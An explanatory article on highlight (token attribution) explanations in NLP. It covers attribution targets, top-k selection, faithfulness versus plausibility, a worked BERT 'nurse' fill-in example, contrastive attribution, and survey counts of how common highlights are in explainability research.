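# Highlight explanations in natural language processing: what they identify and why they are so common

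## What is a highlight explanation?

A highlight explanation marks the parts of a text that contributed most to a language model's output. If a model classifies a film review as positive, for example, the explanation might colour the word "handsome". The colour usually represents a score, and the explanation method computes one score for every unit of the text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this list of scores the most common form of highlight explanation.

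### From text to a target

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model operates on numbers, so it looks up a vector (a list of numbers learned in training) for each token. The original English version of BERT, the most widely used masked language model, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and represents each one with 768 numbers, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 in BERT), and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" in a text about rivers differs from the vector for "bank" in a text about loans.

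To make a prediction, the model multiplies one of these final vectors by a matrix and gets a raw score, called a logit, for every item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $u_1, \dots, u_V$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{u_j}}$$

If there were only two options, with logits of 3.0 and 0.7, their probabilities would be 0.91 and 0.09.

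Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, apply this step to the vector at the end of the text and get probabilities for the next token, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) outlines. A masked language model fills in blanks instead, and it can use the words on both sides of the blank. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and usually replaces them with a mask token, a special vocabulary item that stands for a blank. "Lunch was delicious" might become "lunch was" plus a mask token, and training pushes the model to give "delicious" a high probability in that position. (In a fifth of cases the procedure either substitutes a random token or leaves the original in place, because the model will meet no mask tokens in most of its later uses.)

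Developers generally use masked language models to classify text rather than to write running text. They add a small classifier on top and continue the training on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. The model then produces a score for each class, such as "positive" and "negative".

A highlight explains one of these final numbers, called the target. The target can be the logit or the probability of a word or class, and the choice can change the result. Softmax divides by a sum over all the options, so a token can raise the probability of "positive" just by lowering the logit of "negative". An explanation of the "positive" logit would give that token no credit. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, mention this as an argument for explaining probabilities, since a class's logit doesn't show how that class compares with the others.

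### One number for each token

Formally, an attribution method is a function that takes a model $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $n$ tokens and a target $c$, and returns $n$ numbers:

$$E(f, x, c) = (a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R}$$

The attribution score $a_i$ is how much token $x_i$ contributed to the target. In methods that keep the sign, a negative score means the token lowered the target. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) and *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) define attribution in roughly this way.

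An earlier definition, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also includes a baseline, an "empty" input with which the method compares the real one. The rationale is that a feature's contribution only makes sense relative to the feature's absence. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, a black image is a natural baseline because the network's prediction for it is neutral. Text has no equally obvious baseline, but Bastings and colleagues list zero vectors, mask tokens and the average word vector as candidates.

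As Madsen and colleagues stress, the function explains a single number at a time. A model that writes a 200-token answer has 200 predictions to explain, and a classifier has a separate explanation for each class. One of their examples is the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its correct label is negative, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.18. Someone investigating the mistake would probably ask which words raised the score for "positive". They could just as reasonably ask about "negative", which may produce a different highlight.

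The definition also doesn't cover combinations of words. In a fact-checking example of Sun's, "USA" and "California" appear in different parts of the input, and the verdict depends on the relation between them, which two separate scores can't express. Researchers have therefore extended the idea to scores for pairs of tokens, which fill an $n \times n$ matrix, and to scores for pairs of phrases, though a single list of scores is still the usual form.

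### From scores to a highlight

Suppose an attribution method returns the following invented scores for the review above, with "positive" as the target. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| Token | Score | Top 2 by score | Top 2 ignoring sign | Score above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handsome | +0.30 | marked | marked | marked |
| but | −0.05 | | | |
| unfulfilling | −0.25 | | marked | |
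| suspense | +0.09 | marked | | |
| drama | +0.04 | | | |

Shading every token preserves the most information. A reader can see that "handsome" counted for more than "suspense", and a display with two colours also shows that "unfulfilling" counted against the class. The exact values are lost, though, and some information may be lost before the shading is applied. Some methods compute a score for every entry of a token's vector (768 of them in BERT) and then reduce these scores to one, often by taking a norm, a measure of their overall size. Madsen and colleagues point out that because a norm is never negative, the shading can't separate words that supported the class from words that opposed it.

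Keeping only the top $k$ tokens gives a cleaner picture but discards the sizes of the scores. With $k = 3$, "drama" would be marked exactly like "handsome", though its score is less than a seventh as large. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found no standard value of $k$ in earlier work, where studies had used 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 and 11. A threshold avoids fixing the number of marked tokens, but scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so the same threshold will tend to mark too little of a long text.

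Kamp and colleagues proposed letting the scores determine $k$. Their rule keeps a token if it scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the sentence average. In the example, "suspense" passes, but "drama" fails because it is next to "suspense", even though its score is above the average of 0.026. They tried the rule on pairs of sentences averaging 21 tokens, where human annotators had marked about 4 tokens each. It selected 4.5 tokens on average with one attribution method and 7.3 with another, so the result was at least in the human range. The rule improved agreement between methods only slightly. The two methods that benefited most gained 0.02 or less over a fixed $k$ of 4, and nothing over a fixed $k$ of 5. The rule also breaks up phrases, because it keeps only the peak in a run of high-scoring neighbours.

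These decisions affect research results as well as how explanations are displayed. Two methods will appear to agree more as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence, because both mark almost everything. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns of this inflation and adds that earlier ways of choosing $k$ dynamically did not explicitly account for negative scores. In the film example, the treatment of negative scores determines whether a reader sees "unfulfilling", arguably the most informative word in the review.

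### Names for the same thing, and some neighbours

Researchers use the terms for these explanations inconsistently. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "input attribution" to distinguish scores for tokens from scores for internal components of the model. Bastings and colleagues treat "feature attribution" and "input salience" as synonyms. "Heat map" and "saliency map" properly refer to the shaded display, but many authors use them for the scores too. Some also reserve "saliency methods" for techniques that use gradients. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) objects that "saliency" only describes the content of the explanation, importance scores for input features, which quite different techniques can produce. "Feature importance" is the broadest term, since the features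 may be columns in a table and the scores may describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

"Highlight" has a wide and a narrow sense. Sun counts a full list of scores as a highlight explanation, while Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, mean a subset of the input (words, phrases or sentences). The two senses are compatible if, like Schuff and colleagues, we treat marking text as attribution with only two possible scores, important and unimportant. Other authors call the selected text a "rationale" or "evidence", terms that bring in further assumptions.

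Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them produced by people, and sorted the explanations into highlights, free-text explanations (ordinary sentences), and structured explanations (natural language written under constraints, such as a chain of facts leading to an answer). One of their examples pairs "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" with "A white race dog runs around his yard", which is labeled as contradicting the first sentence. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight could mark "track" and "yard", but it couldn't supply the common knowledge that connects them, because a highlight contains only parts of the input. A structured explanation could state that knowledge as one fact in a chain. Sun's more recent grouping lists highlights alongside free-text explanations and chain-of-thought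 reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

Highlights are local explanations, which means that each one concerns a single prediction. That "handsome" raised the positive score in one review doesn't establish that it would do so in another, let alone that the model has a general rule about the word. A global explanation would describe the model as a whole. Most highlights are also post hoc: someone takes a model that already exists and computes the scores after the prediction. This leaves the model's accuracy untouched and makes the approach widely applicable. It also means that the scores come from a separate procedure, which may or may not track how the model arrived at its output. (Some models have a highlighting step built in.)

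According to Schuff and colleagues, people often read the scores causally, expecting changes to high-scoring tokens to affect the model's behaviour more than changes to low-scoring ones. In the simplest version, deleting "handsome" should lower the probability of "positive", and deleting "drama" should change it less. Many methods measure influence less directly. Gradient-based methods, for instance, measure how the output responds to small changes in a token's vector, which need not correspond to any actual edit of the text.

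This reading also assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) spell out this assumption, without endorsing it, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Language often violates the assumption of independence. In a review, for example, the four tokens of "3 out of 10" indicate a bad film only when they appear together and in order.

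Unsurprisingly, then, methods disagree. Bastings and colleagues compare how four common methods score the token "eastwood" in one review for the same BERT classifier. One ranks it highest, two rank it lowest, and the fourth ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain actors' names to a label would learn very little from these scores. Part of the disagreement may arise because the method that ranks "eastwood" highest uses a norm, which ignores sign. A token that strongly opposed the predicted class could therefore come first under that method and last in a signed ranking.

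### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that earlier work often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those of human annotators, but to assess faithfulness they need to test the model itself.

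The film-rating case shows that a highlight can look sensible without being faithful to the model. Bastings and colleagues cite experiments in which BERT classifiers, trained on film reviews, learned to largely ignore the rest of a review whenever it contained an explicit score such as "3 out of 10". Suppose that such a classifier labels a review negative, and the review also calls the acting wooden. A highlight on "wooden" would look sensible to most readers and match what an annotator might mark, but it would be wrong about the model. A highlight on "3 out of 10" would be faithful, though it would look odd to anyone who expected the classifier to respond to the reviewer's opinions. The odd highlight would help a developer by exposing a shortcut that will fail on reviews without a score.

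Readers can't tell whether a highlight is faithful just by looking at it. Lyu and colleagues consider a sentiment classifier whose highlight marks "the" and "a" but not "awesome" and "great". Either the classifier depends on those empty words, perhaps because of an accident in its training data, or the highlight is unfaithful. A plausible highlight is just as ambiguous, and people are less likely to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. They argue that this may be the worst case if the explanation is unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and describes the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

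Usefulness is distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility, and Sun treats it as a third quality. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although every highlight would misrepresent what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

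## What does a highlight show when a masked language model fills in a blank?

BERT's original task, filling in a blank, gives a small case on which to check what a highlight can establish. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, present a software toolkit for explaining language models' predictions. One of their figures shows BERT completing this sentence:

> The ____ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient.

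BERT's top prediction is "nurse" (47.1%), followed by "woman" (16.4%), "doctor" (10.0%), "mother" (3.4%) and "girl" (3.0%). A heat map highlights "her" and "emergency". Wallace and colleagues conclude from this that BERT "uses" the gendered pronoun and the hospital-related word to predict "nurse".

The example needs no labelled data, because the explanation method takes BERT's own answer as the label. Readers can also fill in the blank themselves and notice which words guided them. That may be why *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a set of lecture slides by Marasović, uses the example to introduce highlights. A match between the map and a reader's own reasons makes the map plausible, but it doesn't show whether BERT relied on "her", or whether "her" made its answer more or less likely.

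### What the map measures

To make the map, Wallace and colleagues scored each token by the length (norm) of its gradient. A high score therefore means that the target is sensitive to small changes in that token's vector.

Their target was the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. With "nurse" as the label, the loss is $-\log p_{\text{nurse}}$, and its gradient is the gradient of the probability multiplied by $-1/p_{\text{nurse}}$, or about −2.1. That factor is the same for every token, and the minus sign doesn't affect the gradient's length, so a map of the probability would have the same relative shading. A map of the logit for "nurse", which doesn't include the competing words' scores, could look quite different. Marasović lists probability, logit and loss as possible targets.

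Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study of image classifiers which had shown that, for most gradient-based methods, explaining a probability amounts to a weighted comparison with all the alternatives. Write $a_i^{(w)}$ for the attribution of token $i$ to the logit of word $w$, before any reduction to a length. The attribution to the probability of "nurse" is then proportional to

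$$a_i^{(\text{nurse})} - \sum_{w \neq \text{nurse}} \alpha_w \, a_i^{(w)}, \qquad \alpha_w = \frac{p_w}{1 - p_{\text{nurse}}}$$

The weights $\alpha_w$ add up to 1, and more likely alternatives get larger weights. For BERT, "woman" has a weight of 0.31, "doctor" 0.19, and "mother" and "girl" 0.06 each. The rest of the vocabulary accounts for the remaining 0.38.

The map therefore compares "nurse" with a mix of words that differ from it in different ways. "Emergency" presumably favours "nurse" over "woman", "mother" and "girl", but it fits "doctor" just as well. "Her" presumably favours "nurse" over "doctor", but it also fits "woman", "mother" and "girl", perhaps better than it fits "nurse", and raising their scores takes probability away from "nurse". Overall, "her" could raise or lower the probability of "nurse", and an unsigned map can't show which.

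The two targets suit different questions. Eriksson and colleagues raised the logit by altering images along its gradient, and raised the probability and the classifier's accuracy by using the weighted comparison instead. For the nurse sentence, the map shows only that the probability of "nurse" would change if the vector for "her" changed slightly, which is a weaker claim than "BERT uses 'her' to predict 'nurse'".

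### What a swap would add

Replacing "her" with "his" and running BERT again would show the direction of the pronoun's effect, which the highlight doesn't. The ratio of the probability of "nurse" to that of "doctor" is a better measure than the probability of "nurse" alone, because "his" would also make "woman", "mother" and "girl" poor fits, which would free up probability for every other word. With "her" in the sentence, the ratio is 47.1 to 10.0, or about 4.7. If it fell well below that with "his", the pronoun would have affected the choice between the two occupations. Wallace and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their toolkit includes a method for searching for substitutions that change a prediction.

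*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) describes a similar test in the other direction, changing the occupation and measuring the pronoun. After "The nurse said that", a language model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The proportional change is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. A number like this gives the direction and size of the effect, and it comes from a sentence that the model could encounter.

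Replacing "her" with "his" removes one piece of evidence and adds another, so the change in the model's prediction combines both effects. Masking the pronoun instead would isolate the effect of removing "her".

Even a large effect in this sentence wouldn't establish that BERT has a general gender bias. "Her" indicates that the missing person is probably a woman, and if the training text mentions far more female nurses than male ones, the pronoun is statistical evidence for "nurse". Showing a general bias requires many sentences and a comparison across occupations. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes such a test, with 60 occupations and 153 sentence structures. One experiment combined 51 of the structures with every occupation to make 3,060 sentences, and compared BERT's probabilities for "he" and "she" in the blank.

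An explicit gender cue also does not always have the influence a reader would expect. *Is She Even Relevant? When BERT Ignores Explicit Gender Cues* (2026) examines a Dutch BERT with sentences such as "De man is een verpleger" ("The man is a nurse"). The sentences vary the subject's gender separately from the gender marking on the occupation word, which shows the effect of each.

Highlights collected from many examples can contribute to a wider test. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) trained models to sort biographies into five medical occupations and examined the five highest-scoring words in each explanation. Gendered words appeared most often for "nurse" and "surgeon", the two occupations with the most lopsided gender ratios in the dataset. Human annotators, asked to mark the words that justified the label, marked no gendered words. These results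 are much better evidence that the models relied on gender than a single heat map would be, though they still depend on the attribution methods being faithful.

### A toy model with a known answer

With BERT, nobody knows in advance what the correct highlight is. An invented model, small enough to write down in full, avoids this problem. It considers three words of the sentence and gives scores (logits) to two candidates for the blank. Let $h$, $e$ and $p$ equal 1 if "her", "emergency" and "patient" are present, and 0 if they are masked. The scores are

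$$s_{\text{nurse}} = h + 2(e + p - ep), \qquad s_{\text{doctor}} = 2(e + p - ep)$$

The expression $e + p - ep$ equals 1 if at least one of the two hospital words is present and 0 if both are masked. So one hospital word adds 2 points to each candidate, and the second adds nothing more. "Her" adds 1 point to "nurse" and nothing to "doctor".

| Masked words | Score for "nurse" | Score for "doctor" | Difference |
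|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| her | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| emergency | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| patient | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| emergency, patient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| her, emergency, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column always equals $h$. "Her" alone decides "nurse" over "doctor", while the hospital words support both equally. (Masking just one hospital word changes nothing, because the other covers for it, and this will cause trouble for methods that remove one word at a time.)

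The toy model also shows how much depends on the target. If the target is the score for "nurse", the hospital words together account for 2 of the 3 points, and a highlight that left them out would be badly incomplete. Now suppose that the target is the probability of "nurse" and that these are the only two candidates. The hospital words cancel out of the softmax, which leaves

$$p_{\text{nurse}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}}$$

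The $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant, not the variable for "emergency". The probability is 0.73 with "her" and 0.50 without it, regardless of the hospital words. A highlight on "emergency" would be right for the first target and wrong for the second, even though the model and the sentence are the same.

Using a mask token to represent a missing word makes particular sense if the model was trained to fill in masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues this for a diffusion language model, a newer kind of text generator that fills in masked positions over a series of steps. Such a model learns during training to treat the mask as "no information at this position". A model that predicts the next word has no equivalent, and zero vectors or padding are unfamiliar inputs to it. Anyone making a highlight for a diffusion model also has to choose a step, since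 the model's preference for a word develops as it fills in the text. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) proposes a method that computes token scores at any chosen step and layer, and demonstrates it on tasks including sentence infilling.

### Why this word and not that one?

Asking why the toy model scored "nurse" so highly is different from asking why it preferred "nurse" to "doctor". Contrastive attribution addresses the second question. It keeps the attribution method but changes the target to the difference between the predicted word's score and the score of a chosen alternative, called the foil. For methods whose scores add and subtract in step with the target, this gives

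$$a_i^{(\text{nurse} - \text{doctor})} = a_i^{(\text{nurse})} - a_i^{(\text{doctor})}$$

In the toy model, "her" contributes 1 to "nurse" and 0 to "doctor", so its contrastive score is 1. The two hospital words together contribute 2 to each, so their contrastive score is 0. In BERT, the logits of "nurse" and "doctor" differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, $\ln 4.7 \approx 1.55$, and a contrastive highlight would divide this difference among the words of the sentence.

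*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) used contrasts to explain the decisions of text classifiers, such as labelling someone a dentist and not a surgeon. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to models that predict the next word. They argue that ordinary highlights are uninformative for these models because choosing one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands depends on many things, including part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and a single highlight mixes the evidence for all of them.

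Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, an early generative model, continues with "barking". An ordinary highlight usually gives most weight to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". That is correct but doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. When the highlight is made to explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the weight moves to "dog". If the alternative is "walking", it moves to "stop", presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

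Yin and Neubig built contrastive versions of three methods: the length of the gradient, the gradient combined with the token's vector (which produces a signed score), and erasure, which measures the effect of blanking out a token. The contrastive gradient length still has no sign. Swapping the predicted word and the foil reverses the gradient but doesn't change its length, so "why 'nurse' and not 'doctor'?" and "why 'doctor' and not 'nurse'?" would produce the same map. They left this version out of their user study, partly because it gives no direction.

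The contrastive scores were tested on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines what the evidence should be. In "Katherine can't help herself", the name rules out "himself". Across 12 grammatical patterns and two models, the contrastive scores matched the expected evidence better overall than the ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage was larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word, where the neighbouring word would otherwise dominate. The test assumes that a model which follows a grammatical rule does so by using the word that a linguist would point to.

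The benefit to users was small. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, where chance accuracy is 50%. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with ordinary highlights (depending on the method), and 64.6% or 65.6% with contrastive ones. On the sentences where GPT-2 had made a mistake, they were right only 52.3% of the time, even with contrastive highlights.

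Yin and Neubig also used contrasts to look for general patterns, by grouping foils that produced similar highlights across 500 sentences. When the predicted word was "he", the foils "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group. GPT-2's choice of gender often depended on names such as "Veronica" and on other gendered words in the text. This is close to what the nurse sentence seems to show, but it is based on many sentences.

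### When a contrast adds little

Eberle and colleagues compared contrastive and ordinary highlights for classifiers and often found almost no difference. On two sentiment datasets, the correlation between the two kinds of highlight was above 0.99. The researchers suggest that with only two classes, evidence for one is also evidence against the other. When the models chose among five medical occupations, the correlations were around 0.9 for RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), about 0.75 for GPT-2 and between 0.38 and 0.62 for T5, another text-generating model. The two kinds of highlight were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer.

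Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, identify a technical reason for this in methods that subtract probabilities. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.90 and "doctor" 0.01, and masking some word halves both. The word's ordinary score is the drop for "nurse", 0.45. Its contrastive score subtracts the drop for "doctor", which gives $0.45 - 0.005 = 0.445$. The two scores are practically the same, although "nurse" is still exactly 90 times as likely as "doctor" and the masked word had no bearing on the choice between them. In the English-to-French speech translation system they studied, contrastive maps made this way correlated at 0.93 with ordinary ones.

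Their solution is to measure the change in the predicted word's share of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{nurse}}}{p_{\text{nurse}} + p_{\text{doctor}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{nurse}} - u_{\text{doctor}})}}$$

In the invented example, the share stays at 0.99, so the score is correctly 0. With this measure, the correlation with ordinary maps fell to 0.33. As the right-hand side shows, the share depends only on the difference between the two logits, so using that difference as the target also avoids the problem.

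Conti and colleagues tested their maps on words whose translation depends on the speaker's gender, such as "curious", which is "curiosa" or "curioso" in Italian. In the French experiments, masking the top 5% of the audio features switched more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine, counting only the outputs that still contained one of the two forms. The rate of switching from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine form may be the system's default. If so, no part of the input triggers it, and masking the input can't undo it. Similarly, if BERT had a built-in preference for one occupation in the nurse sentence, a highlight couldn't show it, because a highlight can only distribute credit among the words that are there.

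*Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a follow-up by Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), supports this explanation. When they replaced the audio information with zeros, they found a strong masculine preference, which the real audio could override. Their contrastive maps also showed that the more accurate of two types of system used first-person pronouns such as "I" to link a gendered word to the speaker. This analysis covered only the 37% to 47% of cases in which masking up to 20% of the top features changed the gender, so the mechanism may not hold for the rest.

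### Contrasts on real mistakes

A contrast is especially natural when a model has made a mistake, because the correct word is an obvious foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained the difference in logits between the wrong token and a correct one for failures of small open-weight models on four standard benchmarks. One prompt is a request for a travel itinerary without commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. In its heat map, the word "commas" in the instruction doesn't count against the comma, whereas in the map for the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly does.

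Tan and colleagues could identify a likely cause from a heat map of the input alone in most of the cases they analysed on three of the benchmarks (instruction following, coding and tasks for AI agents). On the mathematics benchmark, a substantial share remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the model's layers. In one example, the model wrongly ranks the digit 0 above 1 after calculating a power, and the error probably lies in the calculation rather than in how the model weighed the words of the prompt.

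These results cover only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Tan and colleagues needed to contrast the first wrong token with an alternative that would put the model back on track, and they couldn't find a clean pair for the other failures. They also judged by eye whether a heat map revealed the cause, so their judgments depend partly on how plausible the map looked. Their masking experiments are more persuasive, because masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token.

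## Are highlights the most common form of explanation, and why?

Highlights were still the most common form of explanation in natural language processing (NLP) research in 2024, according to the largest available count, but their lead over explanations written in sentences had shrunk to about five percentage points. In papers about large language models, highlights were probably no longer the most common form. In two small surveys of people who use explanation methods, attribution was still well ahead.

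Authors often say that highlights are the most common form of explanation without giving a count. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), for example, names SHAP and LIME, two methods that score tokens by altering the input, as the most common ones for tokenized data. To check a statement like this, we need to decide what to count, because different counts can give quite different answers. The 65 datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed mostly reflect what human annotators have produced, often for training models or checking the models' explanations. Counts of papers reflect what researchers work on, and surveys of users reflect which methods people have tried.

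### An early count

For *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues searched the titles of papers from four major NLP conferences between 2013 and 2019 for words such as "explainability" and "transparent". They found 107 papers and kept the 50 about explaining how a model arrives at a result. At least two reviewers classified each one.

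Of the 50 papers, 29 explained predictions by scoring the importance of features. Another eight used a surrogate, a second, usually simpler model that stands in for the first. All 29 feature-importance papers and four of the surrogate papers displayed their scores as saliency maps, for a total of 33. No more than six papers presented their explanations in natural language.

These numbers suggest that highlights dominated early research, although the selection of papers favoured them. Danilevsky and colleagues left out work on how models behave in general, which would have added other kinds of analysis to the total. Their "saliency" category also included displays other than highlights on an input text, such as those showing which words in a translation correspond to which words in the original.

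### Two thousand papers

Calderon and Reichart (2024) carried out a much larger count in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. They searched the academic database Semantic Scholar and found 14,676 papers with suitable keywords in their titles or abstracts. They gave each title and abstract to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which discarded irrelevant papers and labelled the remaining 2,009 by research field and main kind of explanation. The model labelled each paper three times, and they used the majority answer. One of the researchers also labelled 100 papers by hand, and these labels matched the model's on the kind of explanation in 92% of cases.

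Within NLP, feature attribution fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Language explanations, which cover explanations in sentences and chain-of-thought reasoning, rose from about 10% to about 25%. The next largest categories, probing and mechanistic interpretability, each had a share of 11.2% over the whole decade. Probing tests what information a model's vectors contain, and mechanistic interpretability studies the function of a model's internal components.

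The number of attribution papers probably grew even as their share fell, since Calderon and Reichart report that the number of papers on interpretability doubled after large language models arrived. The 491 attribution papers in the NLP sample averaged 20.6 citations each, which works out to about 32% of the sample's citations, almost the same as their share of papers. Papers on language explanations had about 9% of the citations, though many were recent and had less time to be cited.

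The results for 2023 and 2024 differ sharply depending on whether a paper used a large language model. Calderon and Reichart checked this by searching the abstract for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Llama", and they didn't count BERT as a large language model. The table gives percentages of papers.

| Kind of explanation | NLP, without LLMs | NLP, with LLMs | Other fields, without LLMs | Other fields, with LLMs |
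|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Language explanations | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The move to large language models therefore explains some of attribution's decline, but probably not all of it. Even in NLP papers without these models, attribution's share was 37.4%, below the 45% of 2017.

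Two of Calderon and Reichart's classification decisions make highlights look less common than they are. First, they put LIME and SHAP in a separate category, although both produce scores for words. Adding that category to feature attribution brings the total for NLP papers with large language models to 22.7%, still below the 30.8% for language explanations. Second, they count extracted rationales, which are passages that a model selects from the input to justify its answer, as language explanations, although these are highlights in the narrow sense. They don't report how many extracted rationales there were, but if these made up slightly more than 4 of the 30.8 percentage points, reclassifying them would put highlights ahead. This is unlikely in other fields, where extracted rationales would have to make up more than 10 of the 48.7 points.

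### Recent conference papers

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), mostly from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it was primarily about feature attribution or saliency maps. The answer was yes for 18% of papers. Mechanistic interpretability had 19%, and concept-based explanations led with 31%. Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of broader concepts instead of individual words or pixels. This category includes work on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler components.

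NLP applications appeared in only 26% of the papers, while computer vision applications appeared in 46%. As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about 108 explainability papers from ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference. Attribution was the main subject of only 8.9% of these (about ten papers), compared with 25.0% for concept-based explanations and 26.8% for mechanistic interpretability.

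The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Attribution's share at the machine-learning conferences ranged from 11% at NeurIPS 2024 to 25% at ICML 2024, so a single conference may not be representative. Moshkovitz and colleagues also checked the model's answers on only 25 paper-question pairs and agreed with it on 88% of them. An error rate of 12% is large relative to a share of 8.9%. Still, labelling errors alone seem unlikely to explain the wide gap between attribution and the two leading topics at ACL.

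The two literature surveys differ too much to be combined into one trend that falls from 45% in 2017 to 30% in 2024 and 8.9% in 2025. Calderon and Reichart drew on a database that covers many venues, while the 2025 figure comes from one conference. They also gave each paper a single label, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues asked a separate question about each topic, so a paper on sparse autoencoders could count as both concept-based and mechanistic, and some papers may have matched none of the topics. Calderon and Reichart had no general category for concept-based work and treated sparse autoencoders as mechanistic interpretability. None of the 20 questions in the later survey covered free-text explanations, so it can't show whether these had overtaken highlights by 2025.

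The ACL figures do suggest that researchers' interest had shifted towards the internal workings of models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of all 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy NLP, also suggests this. Explainability became a less common theme there as post-hoc methods lost relevance, then recovered in 2026 because of mechanistic work.

### What users of these methods report

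Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Their main results cover 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods and exclude nine who had used only models simple enough to understand directly. Respondents could name more than one kind of explanation. Feature attribution was the most common, used by 24 of the 34 (70.6%). Concept-based explanations came next at 29.4%, while 23.5% had used explanations produced by language models and 11.8% had used mechanistic interpretability.

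The sample is small and mostly academic, with 70.6% of the 34 respondents working at universities (the same percentage as for attribution) and only six people in industry. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of users, the true figure for attribution could plausibly lie between about 54% and 83%. The survey also wasn't limited to text, so some of the 24 respondents counted under attribution may have been explaining predictions about images or tables.

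In a study specific to text, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, ten of them from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight interviewees had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods. Many were explaining classifiers for tasks such as detecting hate speech, matching résumés to jobs, and accepting or rejecting insurance claims.

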